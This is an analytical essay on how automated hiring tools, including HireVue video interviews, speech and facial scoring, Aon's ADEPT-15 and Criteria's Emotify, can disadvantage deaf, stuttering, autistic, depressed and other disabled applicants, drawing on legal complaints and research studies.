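The best-known case involves D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, the US company that makes TurboTax, when it turned her down for promotion after a HireVue video interview. The ACLU filed her claims with state and federal agencies on 19 March 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman*, 2025). Both companies reject the allegations in her *Complaint of Discrimination*.

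According to the complaint, D.K. joined Intuit in late 2019 as a tax associate, answering customers' questions by phone. She asked for live captions typed by a trained person (CART) to follow what customers said. Intuit refused, and she relied on automatic captions. Customers rated her well, but one of her performance measures was unexpectedly low. Intuit's software compared transcripts of her calls with the scripts she was supposed to follow and reported that she was departing from them. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was not recognising all her words because of her accent.

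According to the complaint, supervisors told her that nothing could be done to measure this more accurately and moved her from phone calls to text chat. She received a bonus every year. In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 tax associates, where her managers praised her communication.

D.K. joined Intuit's accessibility team in 2023 and warned its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She alleges that she never heard of any action being taken. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager job, and in June 2024 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. She again asked for human captioning. Intuit replied that she could switch on subtitles in HireVue, but when she started the interview the option wasn't there. She used the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated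 words. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions, mostly about how she would handle management problems.

Intuit rejected her in August 2024. A feedback email the following month advised her to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". She believed that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the email because of its return address and generic wording. D.K. (2025) called the advice about listening "deeply offensive" in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*.

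HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and was based on a mistaken assumption about the technology. "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment," he said. Intuit also called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

HireVue's denial matters because the company sells video interviews both with and without automated scoring. If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored D.K.'s answers, and the interview can't be an example of a transcript distorting a competency score. The complaint doesn't quote a score or a transcript. Its claim that HireVue's AI was involved is based on how the platform can work and on the feedback email. Outsiders can't settle the point without Intuit's or HireVue's records.

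Even if HireVue's account is accurate, the captions could have affected the result. An applicant who has to work out a question from faulty captions may answer a slightly different question, and a human reviewer could easily mistake that for poor listening.

The script measure is stronger evidence than the interview, though it is also an allegation. HireVue's denial doesn't cover it, because the software was Intuit's. Intuit presumably wanted to know whether D.K. followed her scripts, but the software measured how closely a transcript matched them. Her customer ratings could not show whether she followed the scripts, but a low score alongside good ratings was a reason to listen to the calls. According to the complaint, she and her manager identified the cause. Intuit then moved her to a job where the faulty measure no longer applied, which left it in place for the next employee with a deaf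 accent.

The filing accuses the companies of violating the Americans with Disabilities Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. As of early December 2026, no ruling, settlement or lawsuit appears to be public. Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, describes only the complaint to the two agencies on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. The ACLU (2026) raised similar concerns about accents and video interviews in an October complaint to California's civil rights agency, though that complaint is mainly about a different kind of test made by another vendor, Criteria Corporation.

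### Scoring pace and pauses

Some software scores how people speak as well as what they say. Automated fluency scoring usually starts by marking when each word or stretch of speech begins and ends. The program can then calculate words per minute, the share of time spent silent, and the average number of words between long pauses. A model combines these measures into a fluency score or uses them as evidence of confidence or communication skill.

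Suppose two applicants give the same 150-word answer. The first takes 60 seconds, including 10 seconds of silence across 10 long pauses. The second stutters, with frequent blocks, and takes 90 seconds, including 40 seconds of silence across 25 long pauses.

| Measure | Fluent applicant | Applicant who stutters |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 150 | 100 |
| Words per minute, leaving out silences | 180 | 180 |
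| Share of time in silence | 17% | 44% |
| Average words between long pauses | About 14 | About 6 |

Three of the four measures look much worse for the applicant who stutters, although the answers are identical. Here the blocks caused all three differences, so these are not separate pieces of evidence. Leaving out silences removes the effect on pace in this example, but it wouldn't for someone who mainly repeats or stretches sounds, because that time counts as speech.

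Transcript errors make the measures even less reliable. If the software writes down every repetition, the speaker appears to use more words and to keep starting again. If it drops a stretch of speech, the speaker appears slower, and the gap may count as a pause. Removing disfluencies from the text therefore solves only part of the problem when another program measures timing from the audio.

Human judgements of people who stutter are no safer as training data. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) reviews research in which listeners judged people who stutter to be anxious, unreliable or less competent. Hiring panels and career advisers were also less likely to recommend them for jobs that involve communication.

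Many people who stutter also work hard to hide it. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić describe people who script conversations in advance or avoid speaking. In an interview, someone might give a short, safe answer to have fewer blocks. The recording would sound fairly fluent, but the transcript would contain less evidence of what the person can do. Better speech recognition or a corrected pause measure would not recover what the person left out.

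Tests of spoken English are a useful comparison because they often score fluency openly, as part of the ability they are meant to measure. But a pause measure can give the same score to a learner who is searching for a word, which reflects their English, and a native speaker who blocks on a word they know. Pauses are just as ambiguous in a job interview, and there is less reason to count them unless the job requires quick speech.

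Software that holds a conversation can harm applicants before any scoring starts. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite research in which voice assistants cut off people who stutter in the middle of a command. An AI interviewer could similarly mistake a few seconds of silence for the end of an answer when the applicant is blocked on a word, and move on to the next question. The transcript of what the applicant managed to say might then have an error rate of zero and still leave out most of the answer.

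## Can enthusiasm or engagement be read from a face or a voice?

Faces and voices carry some information about how a person feels, but too little for software to rank strangers by enthusiasm. For some disabled people, face and voice carry almost none. Software can therefore transcribe every word of an answer correctly and still mark the applicant down for looking bored or sounding flat.

### From a smile to a label

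Much of the software that analyses faces builds on the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered catalogue of visible facial movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Movement 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, 6 raises the cheeks and 4 lowers the brows. The software finds the face in each frame of a video, estimates how strongly each movement appears, and compares the pattern with examples that people have labelled. It usually labels raised cheeks and lip corners as "happy", and lowered brows with tightened lips as "angry".

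Emotion recognition software often produces a confidence score for each label on a fixed list. In 2018 Microsoft advertised a service with eight labels, including contempt, surprise and "neutral". Such a list has no label for someone who is concentrating, in pain or trying to remember a date.

"Engaged" and "energetic" have no standard set of movements, so designers choose their own measures. Engagement might be measured as the share of time an applicant's eyes point at the camera, combined with how steadily the head faces forward and how often it nods. Energy might be measured by loudness, variation in pitch and words per minute. Other systems, like the research models described earlier, skip the emotion labels and learn directly from raters' opinions. In both designs, software may detect an applicant's facial movements without detecting what they mean, as the Association for Psychological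 Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) noted.

### The dispute over facial expressions

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), examined what it calls the common view, that an observer can readily infer someone's emotional state from their face. It concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but they are often angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons. Researchers also know too little about how culture and situation change the link between emotion and expression.

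Lisa Feldman Barrett, the neuroscientist who led the review, told the *Washington Post* that software might take a furrowed brow as a sign that an applicant for a sales job angers easily, although people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or when they have gas (Harwell, 2019, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*). *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) makes a similar point about smiles. A smile with a long gaze and a close approach may well mean affection on a date, but not in a boxing ring or on a used-car lot.

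Other psychologists thought the review too negative. Tracy, of the University of British Columbia, and her co-authors replied that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They wanted researchers to measure the voice, head and body as well as the face. That might improve accuracy, and interview software already often combines several signals. But it wouldn't give software a fixed list of which signals mean which emotions. Barrett and colleagues quote two researchers from the other side of the dispute, Keltner and Cordaro, who also reject a one-to-one match between emotions and either facial movements or vocal cues.

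In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled studies that recorded both what people felt and what their faces did. On average, the intensity of the reported emotion correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. The association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and the critics argued that it would have been larger if the pool had included studies that follow one person over time.

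The two sides disagree less about the figures than about what counts as a strong link. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that emotions influence faces. It is poor evidence about an individual. If feeling and expression both follow a bell curve, and an employer picks the more expressive of two random applicants, the chance that this applicant also feels the emotion more strongly is

½ + arcsin(0.30) / π ≈ 0.60

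A coin toss would give 0.50.

Results look better when each person is compared only with themselves. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a 2024 study of competitive tennis matches, the within-player correlation between strength of feeling and strength of expression was 0.58 after points won and 0.64 after points lost. A given player tends to be more expressive after a point that matters more to them, and someone who knows the player could make good use of that. An interview tool compares different people, usually after one short recording of each. Without a record of how expressive each person normally is, it may miss that a reserved applicant's faint smile means as much as another applicant's grin.

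Happiness is one of the easier emotions to recognise. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent expressions. But enthusiasm for a job isn't the same as happiness, and some feelings have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists envy and regret among them, and argues that whether an emotion has an outward display depends on the costs and benefits of showing it. Job applicants have an obvious reason to look keen in an interview even if they aren't.

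The extra step from happiness to enthusiasm weakens the evidence further. Suppose looking happy correlates with feeling happy at 0.30, and feeling happy during an interview correlates with interest in the job at 0.50, which is probably an overestimate. If nothing else connects looking happy with interest in the job, the two correlate at 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so looking happy accounts for about 2% of the variation in interest.

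### Conditions that change the signal

Those figures are averages over many people, and some disabilities remove even the weak link. Facial paralysis is the clearest case. Imagine that half of all applicants are keen on a job, and that 60% of the keen ones smile when they talk about it, compared with 30% of the others. If an applicant doesn't smile, the chance that they are keen falls from 50% to

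(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

An applicant whose face is paralysed will not smile, whether keen or not. The probabilities of not smiling, 0.4 and 0.7 in the earlier example, therefore both become 1, and the chance that the applicant is keen stays at 50%. The software has measured the face correctly, but the result contains no information about the applicant's interest. A tool without information about the paralysis will treat this applicant like anyone else who didn't smile. A man in the study by Luria and colleagues, whose face was severely disfigured by a shotgun blast, told them, "I can't really smile or frown."

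Parkinson's disease stills the face and often makes the voice quieter and more monotonous. Adding voice analysis to face analysis therefore wouldn't correct the error, because the illness affects both signals and they would appear to confirm each other. Symptoms can also vary over the day as medication takes effect and wears off, so the same person might seem more enthusiastic at 11 a.m. than at 3 p.m.

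Gaze is the main problem for blind applicants. An applicant who can't see the camera may not be able to look at it, and some blind people's eyes move involuntarily. A gaze tracker may record these eye positions and movements accurately and still report low engagement from someone who is listening closely. A participant with a vision disability told Luria and colleagues that blind people might not know how to keep smiling, and that a neutral expression should not count as failing.

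Autistic people's gaze, facial expression and tone of voice may differ from what raters expect. Unusual eye contact is part of the diagnostic description of autism, and some autistic people look away because it helps them listen. One neurodivergent participant told Kameswaran and colleagues, "My tone doesn't always sound how I'm meaning it to." The same person found it hard to look at a camera and expected AI to deduct points for these "autistic traits". Autistic people vary so much that no fixed correction to the score would suit them all.

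Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a less clear case. Its diagnostic criteria include fidgeting and seeming not to listen when spoken to directly, so a tool that treats a still head and a steady gaze as engagement is nearly scoring people on those criteria. Some people with ADHD move to concentrate, and for them a low score is wrong. Others lose track of a question, and a low score may be accurate for that moment. It would still be weak evidence about their interest in the job, since half an hour alone with a webcam is unlike most work.

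Depression is the hardest case to judge because it can slow speech, flatten pitch and make smiling rarer, but loss of interest is also one of its main symptoms. A low enthusiasm score might correctly reflect how a depressed applicant feels that week, but an employer would be wrong to treat it as a lasting trait or a reaction to this particular job. A participant with physical and mental health conditions told Kameswaran and colleagues that making eye contact was painful on some days. A human interviewer could ask about it, but the participant didn't see how AI could work out the reason.

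The medical claims in these accounts are mostly well established, but the size of the penalty in any commercial product is not well established and would depend on how much weight the product gives each signal.

### Two studies of disabled applicants

Luria and colleagues did their research for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, between November 2023 and May 2024. Eleven of their 17 participants had or were seeking hourly jobs, and the other six were lawyers or law students. Each took up to eight assessments over two sessions, then discussed them in an interview of about an hour. The assessments came from test-preparation websites and imitated the tests employers use. Companies related to these websites sell tests to employers, but the researchers couldn't confirm that those tests were identical to the ones participants took.

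Fourteen participants completed the video interview. Each recorded answers to nine questions, and software gave the expression in each answer one of six labels. The software labelled only one participant "happy", for two answers, and labelled that person's other seven answers "disgust". Across all the answers, 40% of the labels were "neutral", 18% "angry" and 17% "surprise".

This result is stronger evidence that the software is inaccurate than that it is biased against disabled people. Nobody without a disability took the same interview, as Luria and colleagues acknowledge, so the labels might have been just as odd for anyone. Few people smile broadly while explaining how they would deal with a difficult customer. The format probably matters too, since one participant who normally shows emotion readily found it hard to do so without an interviewer to respond to. But the software labelled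 about 23 of the 126 answers (nine from each of 14 people) "angry", and it is hard to believe that so many practice answers were given in anger. More likely, the software mistook effort, speech or the resting shape of a face for emotion.

Another assessment reversed the task and asked participants to name the emotion in each of 40 photographs within three minutes. The 15 who completed it averaged 31.2 out of 100. An autistic participant objected that the photographs removed the social context many autistic people use to work out how someone feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* supports the objection, since the test assumes that a face on its own has one correct reading. The low average may also reflect the time limit and, for some participants, poor eyesight.

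Kameswaran and colleagues asked broader questions in five focus groups with 11 people and interviews with another eight. All 19 were disabled US residents who had looked for work in the previous three years, and nine had experience of AI interviews. The researchers showed everyone a HireVue marketing video, explained how such systems measure faces and voices, and then explained how the systems turn those measurements into scores for qualities such as excitement. They asked for reactions after each stage.

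Participants called the interviews "creepy" and "dehumanizing", although a few liked doing them at home and at a convenient time. They expected the effects to differ between disabilities. A wheelchair user whose speech and face are typical might not be disadvantaged, while someone with a speech impairment would score badly on vocal measures. Several also missed being able to explain why they were looking away, or to ask what a question meant, as they could in an ordinary interview.

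The researchers' explanations probably influenced some of these reactions. They told participants that AI "like HireVue" analyses facial expressions, which HireVue says it stopped doing years earlier. They also write that such platforms detect disability automatically, but concede that it is unclear how. Participants who objected to these features may have been objecting to things the product doesn't do. None of the nine who had done AI interviews had succeeded in one, but most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and the study has no comparison group.

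Studies like these are good at finding mechanisms. One man who physically cannot smile is enough to show that a smile-based score won't work for everyone, and a researcher without his disability might never have thought of the problem. These studies can also describe the burden an assessment places on the person taking it, which scores don't record. But they can't measure how often disabled applicants lose jobs this way. That would take hundreds of disabled and non-disabled people doing the same interview, along with some independent evidence of how well each could do the job.

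### Masking

Some participants in Kameswaran and colleagues' study hide their disabilities in interviews, which is known as masking. They watch their gestures, adjust their tone and rehearse answers to come across as non-disabled. They described this as physically and emotionally tiring, and some felt it denied part of who they were. One blind participant asked, "Why should someone who is disabled have to accommodate the norms of non-disabled?"

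Masking also takes attention that an applicant needs for the questions. One participant in Luria and colleagues' study spent most of their mental effort on not revealing a disability by accident. An autistic applicant who concentrates on looking at the camera may get a better engagement score but give a worse answer. Their engagement score partly measures how well they mask. Someone with facial paralysis can't mask this way, so the penalty is likely to be largest for people with the least control over what the system measures.

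Non-disabled applicants also change their behavior for the software. Harwell described universities that trained students in how to look and speak for HireVue, and a Reddit user who recommended gluing googly eyes to the webcam to make eye contact easier. HireVue told applicants, "Do what feels most natural to you." While the company was scoring faces and voices, this advice would have been risky for an applicant who naturally looks away and speaks in a level voice.

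### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue launched its AI assessments in 2014, and by late 2019 more than 100 employers had used them on over a million job seekers. In Harwell's article, Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief industrial-organisational psychologist, says a half-hour interview could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score. The system used them to judge, for example, how excited someone seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. Loren Larsen, the chief technology officer, defended the system as more objective than recruiters, who he said reject people for their shoes or untucked shirts.

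In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, which had claimed to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC (2021) called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, but didn't announce this until January 2021, when it also published an outside audit of its algorithms.

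HireVue gave two reasons for dropping visual analysis. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs it correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did, and that software had become so much better at analysing language that non-verbal data added little. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported her figures, which showed that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The second reason was public concern about bias. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told Kahn that given this concern, the small gain "wasn't worth" it.

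A signal that makes up 29% of some scores can still contribute only 0.25% of the predictive power. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's facial expressions usually match their words, so for most applicants the face adds little to what the software has already measured from the answer. But when the two don't match, the facial points can distort the score. Suppose a simplified score gives up to 71 points for words and voice and up to 29 for the face. Two applicants give equally good answers, worth 60 points each. One has a lively face and gets 25 more, for a total of 85. The other has Parkinson's disease and gets 5 more, for a total of 65. If such applicants are rare, removing the facial points would hardly change the model's average accuracy, but it would close the 20-point gap between these two.

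Neither of HireVue's stated reasons was about disability, and the company didn't concede that its earlier scores had been unfair. Zuloaga still thought smiling might matter in some customer-facing jobs. The figures are also HireVue's own, and they are believable mainly because they go against its earlier marketing. But a company dropping a controversial feature also has a reason to call it unimportant.

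HireVue didn't stop using facial analysis immediately. Zuloaga's announcement covered "new assessment models", and an article reposted by Low (2021) reported that existing models would keep using facial characteristics into 2021. Pauses and tone of voice were also still small factors in the scores in February 2021, when HireVue was reviewing them for bias. By 2022 the company said it didn't assess tone either.

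### What is still in use

Outsiders can't easily tell which products score faces or tone in 2026, partly because vendors can change their models without notice. Of the tools already described, HireVue's and Aon's reportedly don't score faces. Kameswaran and colleagues describe AI interviews in general as combining eye contact, pitch and wording, but they rely partly on older accounts of HireVue, so their description is weak evidence about current products. The software that Luria and colleagues tested did label faces in 2024, though on a practice website. Some smaller vendors probably still sell facial or vocal scoring, but the number of employers who buy it is unknown.

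Parker told Kahn in 2021 that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its automated scores, and that people reviewed the videos for the other customers. Those reviewers can misread a face just as the raters described earlier can, so switching off the software doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

For people already in work, the best-documented recent example is Burger King's headset trial, which tracks polite words but reportedly not tone. Barrett and her co-authors also worried about the use of facial expressions in education. Software that estimates pupils' attention from their gaze would make the same errors about a child who is blind or autistic or has ADHD, and could repeat them in every lesson. The European Union now bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

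## When does a personality test become a test for autism or depression?

A personality questionnaire doesn't use a camera or microphone, so an applicant's accent or facial expressions can't cause errors in the score. If an autistic applicant truthfully answers that they avoid large groups, the test may give them a low score for "liveliness". The software has recorded the answer correctly, and the low score follows from how the trait is defined. But the score may still be a poor reason to reject them if the job is driving a lorry.

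The best-documented examples are Aon's ADEPT-15 questionnaire and Criteria Corporation's emotional-intelligence test, Emotify. The ACLU has filed complaints about both, mainly because they resemble the tests clinicians use to assess autism. There is less evidence that autistic or depressed applicants score lower, and none of it comes from these two products.

### How ADEPT-15 works

The most detailed public account is the ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, the 2024 filing against Aon described earlier. It draws on a 166-page technical manual that Aon later took offline. Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, scores 15 constructs. Ten come from the Big Five, including liveliness, flexibility, positivity and composure, and the other five are humility, awareness, mastery, power and ambition.

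The test takes about 25 to 30 minutes, according to ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), which also covers ADEPT-15. Each screen shows two statements, such as one about getting on with colleagues and one about staying level-headed. The applicant chooses the one they agree with more and marks how strongly they agree. They can't skip a pair or agree with both. Aon generally pairs statements that sound equally flattering, so applicants can't improve their scores just by choosing the nicer one.

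The software estimates the applicant's level on each trait as the test goes on, and uses the estimates to choose the next pair of statements. It has more than 1,000 statements, which can form hundreds of thousands of pairs. Someone whose early answers suggest low liveliness will get more statements aimed at the low end of that trait.

The ACLU argues that adaptive selection makes autistic applicants more likely to end up with extreme scores. This is one of its weaker arguments, because adaptive selection mainly makes an estimate more precise, which doesn't necessarily make a low score lower. A more likely harm is that an autistic applicant sees one statement after another about social difficulty and concludes that the employer doesn't want people like them.

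Employers can receive the trait scores, an overall score for fit with the job, and suggested interview questions. In its guide to interpreting the results, Aon advises employers to consider very high or very low scores carefully, because such scores are rarer and tend to reflect stronger preferences.

### The overlap with autism and depression

The ACLU compared some ADEPT-15 statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen adults for autism, the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) and the Ritvo Autism Asperger Diagnostic Scale–Revised (RAADS-R). Neither questionnaire is enough by itself to diagnose autism.

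| ADEPT-15, as the ACLU reports it | RAADS-R | AQ |
|---|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | "It can be very hard to read someone's face, hand and body movements" | "I find it difficult to work out people's intentions" |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | "I like to be by myself as much as I can" | "I find social situations easy" (disagreeing suggests autism) |
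| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | "I like things to be exactly the same day after day" | "New situations make me anxious" |
| "I have been told on occasion that I offended someone without even realizing it" | "I am often surprised when others tell me I have been rude" | "Other people frequently tell me that what I've said is impolite" |

The ACLU's client, an autistic man who took the test when applying to a mid-sized US company, recalled the first two ADEPT-15 statements from memory, so the exact wording may be wrong. He may also have remembered these statements because they reminded him of autism questionnaires. The others presumably come from a demonstration video that Aon published. But the ACLU found several close matches even though it had seen only a handful of the 1,000 or more statements.

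The trait definitions also overlap with diagnostic features of autism. The two main diagnostic criteria are a lasting difference in social communication and repetitive or restricted behaviour, which can include a strong need for routine. Aon defines liveliness as being "outgoing, energetic, and socially confident", which overlaps with the first criterion, as does awareness, its version of emotional intelligence. Flexibility, which covers being adaptable and open-minded, overlaps with the second.

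Positivity has the clearest link to depression. Aon defines it as the extent to which someone is "happy, optimistic, and resilient", and a depressed person is likely to be less happy and optimistic than usual. Composure, or how calm and relaxed someone is, has a similar link to anxiety. Aon bases both traits on the Big Five trait of neuroticism, which Aon's manual describes as a tendency to feel unpleasant emotions easily, including anxiety and depression.

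Aon considered disability when it wrote the test. Outside lawyers reviewed every statement, and Aon changed or removed those that mentioned seeing, speaking or hearing. For example, "noticing" could replace "seeing". This removes a problem for blind applicants but doesn't change the definition of liveliness. The ACLU found no sign in the manual that specialists in autism or mental health had reviewed the statements.

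The awareness score is also unreliable. Aon gave people the test twice, two weeks apart, and their two awareness scores correlated at only 0.44. If an employer set the cutoff at the average score, about 35% of people would pass one time and fail the other. Ten of the 15 traits had correlations below 0.7, the minimum that Aon's own blog advises employers to accept. Scores this noisy are a weak basis for rejecting anyone, and the noise also limits how closely the awareness score can track autism.

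### The same traits in scored speech

Aon's video interview tool, vidAssess-AI, looks for ADEPT-15 traits in what applicants say. The ACLU worked out how it works from a patent and a dissertation by one of the tool's developers. Aon links each interview question to particular traits. IBM's Watson service transcribes the answer, and a language model then labels parts of the transcript as positive or negative signs of a trait. An Aon promotional video shows a transcript with green circles beside positive phrases and red circles beside negative ones.

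Suppose an applicant is asked about a time when plans changed at work and answers, "I asked for the new schedule in writing, because I work best when I know what's coming." The transcript has no errors, and the answer describes a sensible way to cope with change. The software might still treat the second half of the answer as a sign of inflexibility.

Scoring only the words ought to help autistic applicants. *Using selection tests to hire autistic employees* (Whelpley, Fezzey and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which raters judged mock interviews with autistic and non-autistic people. Autistic interviewees got lower ratings than non-autistic interviewees when raters watched the videos, but higher ratings when raters read transcripts. A tool that searches the transcript for liveliness could bring back some of the disadvantage autistic interviewees had on video.

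### Emotify and the complaint against Criteria

ADEPT-15 asks applicants whether they can read faces, while Emotify tests them on it. Revelian developed Emotify, and Criteria launched it in North America in 2020. In the first of its three parts, Matching Faces, the applicant sees a face and a word and says whether the word matches the emotion. This part has 30 rounds of three seconds each, according to Criteria's *Emotify*, a help page for employers. The second part asks applicants to predict people's emotional reactions to everyday situations, and the third asks for the best way to manage an emotion. Criteria calls the test appropriate for any role, especially jobs that need strong interpersonal skills.

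On 6 October 2026 the national ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria. They argue that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic applicants. In one such test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people judge mental states from photographs of eyes. The two groups also argue that Emotify probably counts as a medical or psychological examination, which employers generally can't require before making a conditional job offer.

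Matching Faces could also disadvantage other applicants. Three seconds isn't long for someone with dyslexia to read a word and compare it with a face, or for someone with low vision to make out the expression. The task also depends on each face having one correct interpretation, which research on expressions gives good reason to doubt.

Criteria doesn't appear to have answered the complaint publicly. Its marketing describes Emotify as objective and free of "self-report or other potential biases", which is partly fair, since applicants don't describe themselves. Criteria had earlier announced that it was providing tests to Specialisterne, an organisation that helps neurodivergent people find work. In that announcement, it argued that interviews had caused "acute adverse impact" for neurodivergent job seekers, and proposed using tests of problem-solving and critical thinking to find people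 whom interviews overlook. That argument has some support, but it doesn't apply to a test of reading faces.

### Do autistic applicants score lower?

Similar wording doesn't prove that autistic people get lower scores. An employer might use only some of the traits, and autistic people who apply for jobs may differ from those in clinical studies. The ACLU relies partly on a 2019 meta-analysis by Lodi-Smith and colleagues, which found that autism is associated with higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four Big Five traits. Another meta-analysis linked depression and anxiety to high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. These findings are averages from general personality tests, mostly taken outside hiring.

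Whelpley and colleagues ran a study that was closer to a hiring test. In June 2022 they recruited 107 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All the autistic participants and nearly all the others had jobs. Everyone took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, a short reasoning test and a situational judgement test. The situational judgement test described 12 customer-service situations and asked participants to pick the best and worst of five responses to each.

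The evidence on games is more encouraging. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 graduate applicants from the general population. Willis worked for HireVue. As part of a real job application, each person played one of two pairs of short games that involved remembering numbers and matching moving shapes.

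The table gives the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentage of autistic people who would pass if an employer set the cut-off so that 70% of the comparison group passed. These percentages are rough because the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

| Test | Gap | Autistic people who would pass |
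|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.98 | 32% |
| Situational judgement | 0.84 | 38% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 43% |
| Agreeableness | 0.59 | 47% |
| Reasoning | 0.52 | 50% |
| Openness | 0.23 | 62% |
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 64% |
| Games: recalling strings, matching shapes | 0.22 | 62% |
| Games: recalling and adding numbers, matching shapes | −0.04 | 71% |

The last two rows come from Willis and colleagues and the rest from Whelpley and colleagues. The extraversion gap could easily be due to chance. Aon bases liveliness on extraversion, so this is a problem for the claim about that trait. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, so the largest gap supports the concern about positivity and composure.

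Some of the other large gaps may not be real. A personality score adds up answers to several statements that should correlate, and psychologists measure how strongly they do on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. For agreeableness, the figure was 0.82 among non-autistic participants but 0.10 among autistic ones. Whelpley and colleagues suggest that autistic people may interpret statements such as "Am the life of the party" differently. If so, the score doesn't measure the same trait in both groups, which is a separate problem from a badly chosen definition.

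Careless answers are another possible explanation, although Whelpley and colleagues had already removed seven inattentive people from each group. People who guessed on the situational judgement test would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The autistic group averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 3.49. Their scores did correlate with conscientiousness and emotional stability, so they can't all have been guessing. But the study relied on self-reported diagnoses, and Whelpley and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have falsely claimed one to take part.

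The emotional stability result is harder to dismiss. The autistic group's answers were fairly consistent with one another, at 0.76, and averaged 2.54 on a five-point scale, whereas random answers would pull the average towards 3. The gap also agrees with the earlier research, though its exact size could easily differ among real applicants.

The results for games are reassuring within limits. The study was large enough to detect gaps of about 0.36 reliably, but it could have missed smaller ones. Its autistic participants were graduates or students using a specialist recruitment service, and Willis and colleagues warn that the findings don't extend to tests of personality or emotional intelligence. The findings also don't show that every memory game is fair to autistic applicants. Aon's gridChallenge makes applicants remember the positions of shapes while doing a second task, and the ACLU cites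 meta-analyses in which autistic people did worse on measures of working memory. Aon's own study of gridChallenge compared average scores by race and found that Black test-takers scored 0.48 standard deviations below white ones. A similar study could compare disabled and non-disabled people if enough of them agreed to take part.

Even with a gap as large as 0.98, the personality test would be a very poor test for autism. If 2% of applicants are autistic and the employer uses the cut-off in the table, about 96% of the people who fail will not be autistic. But autistic applicants would pass at less than half the rate of everyone else. A test can therefore exclude most autistic applicants even if its vendor is right that it doesn't diagnose anyone.

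### Does the job need the trait?

Some jobs need these qualities. A nurse has to notice when a patient is frightened, and a receptionist who dislikes meeting people may be unhappy and do the job badly. *It Works Without Words*, a paper on developing a face-matching test for working adults, argues that recognising other people's emotions can matter for job performance, leadership and bargaining. Whelpley and colleagues note that personality tests have helped employers predict performance for more than three decades.

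Aon says it designed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to have minimal differences by disability status. It also reports a case study in which applicants who disclosed disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. As the ACLU quotes it, the claim includes no figures or information about which disabilities the applicants had. Many autistic and depressed applicants don't disclose, so the pass rate among those who do is weak evidence about the rest.

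A better defence of ADEPT-15 is that employers can choose which of its 15 traits to use. An employer hiring machinists could drop liveliness and awareness and keep the traits that bear on careful work. But Aon markets the test for "all functions and roles" and includes it in a set of assessments for drivers and machine operators, jobs that don't seem to need someone outgoing.

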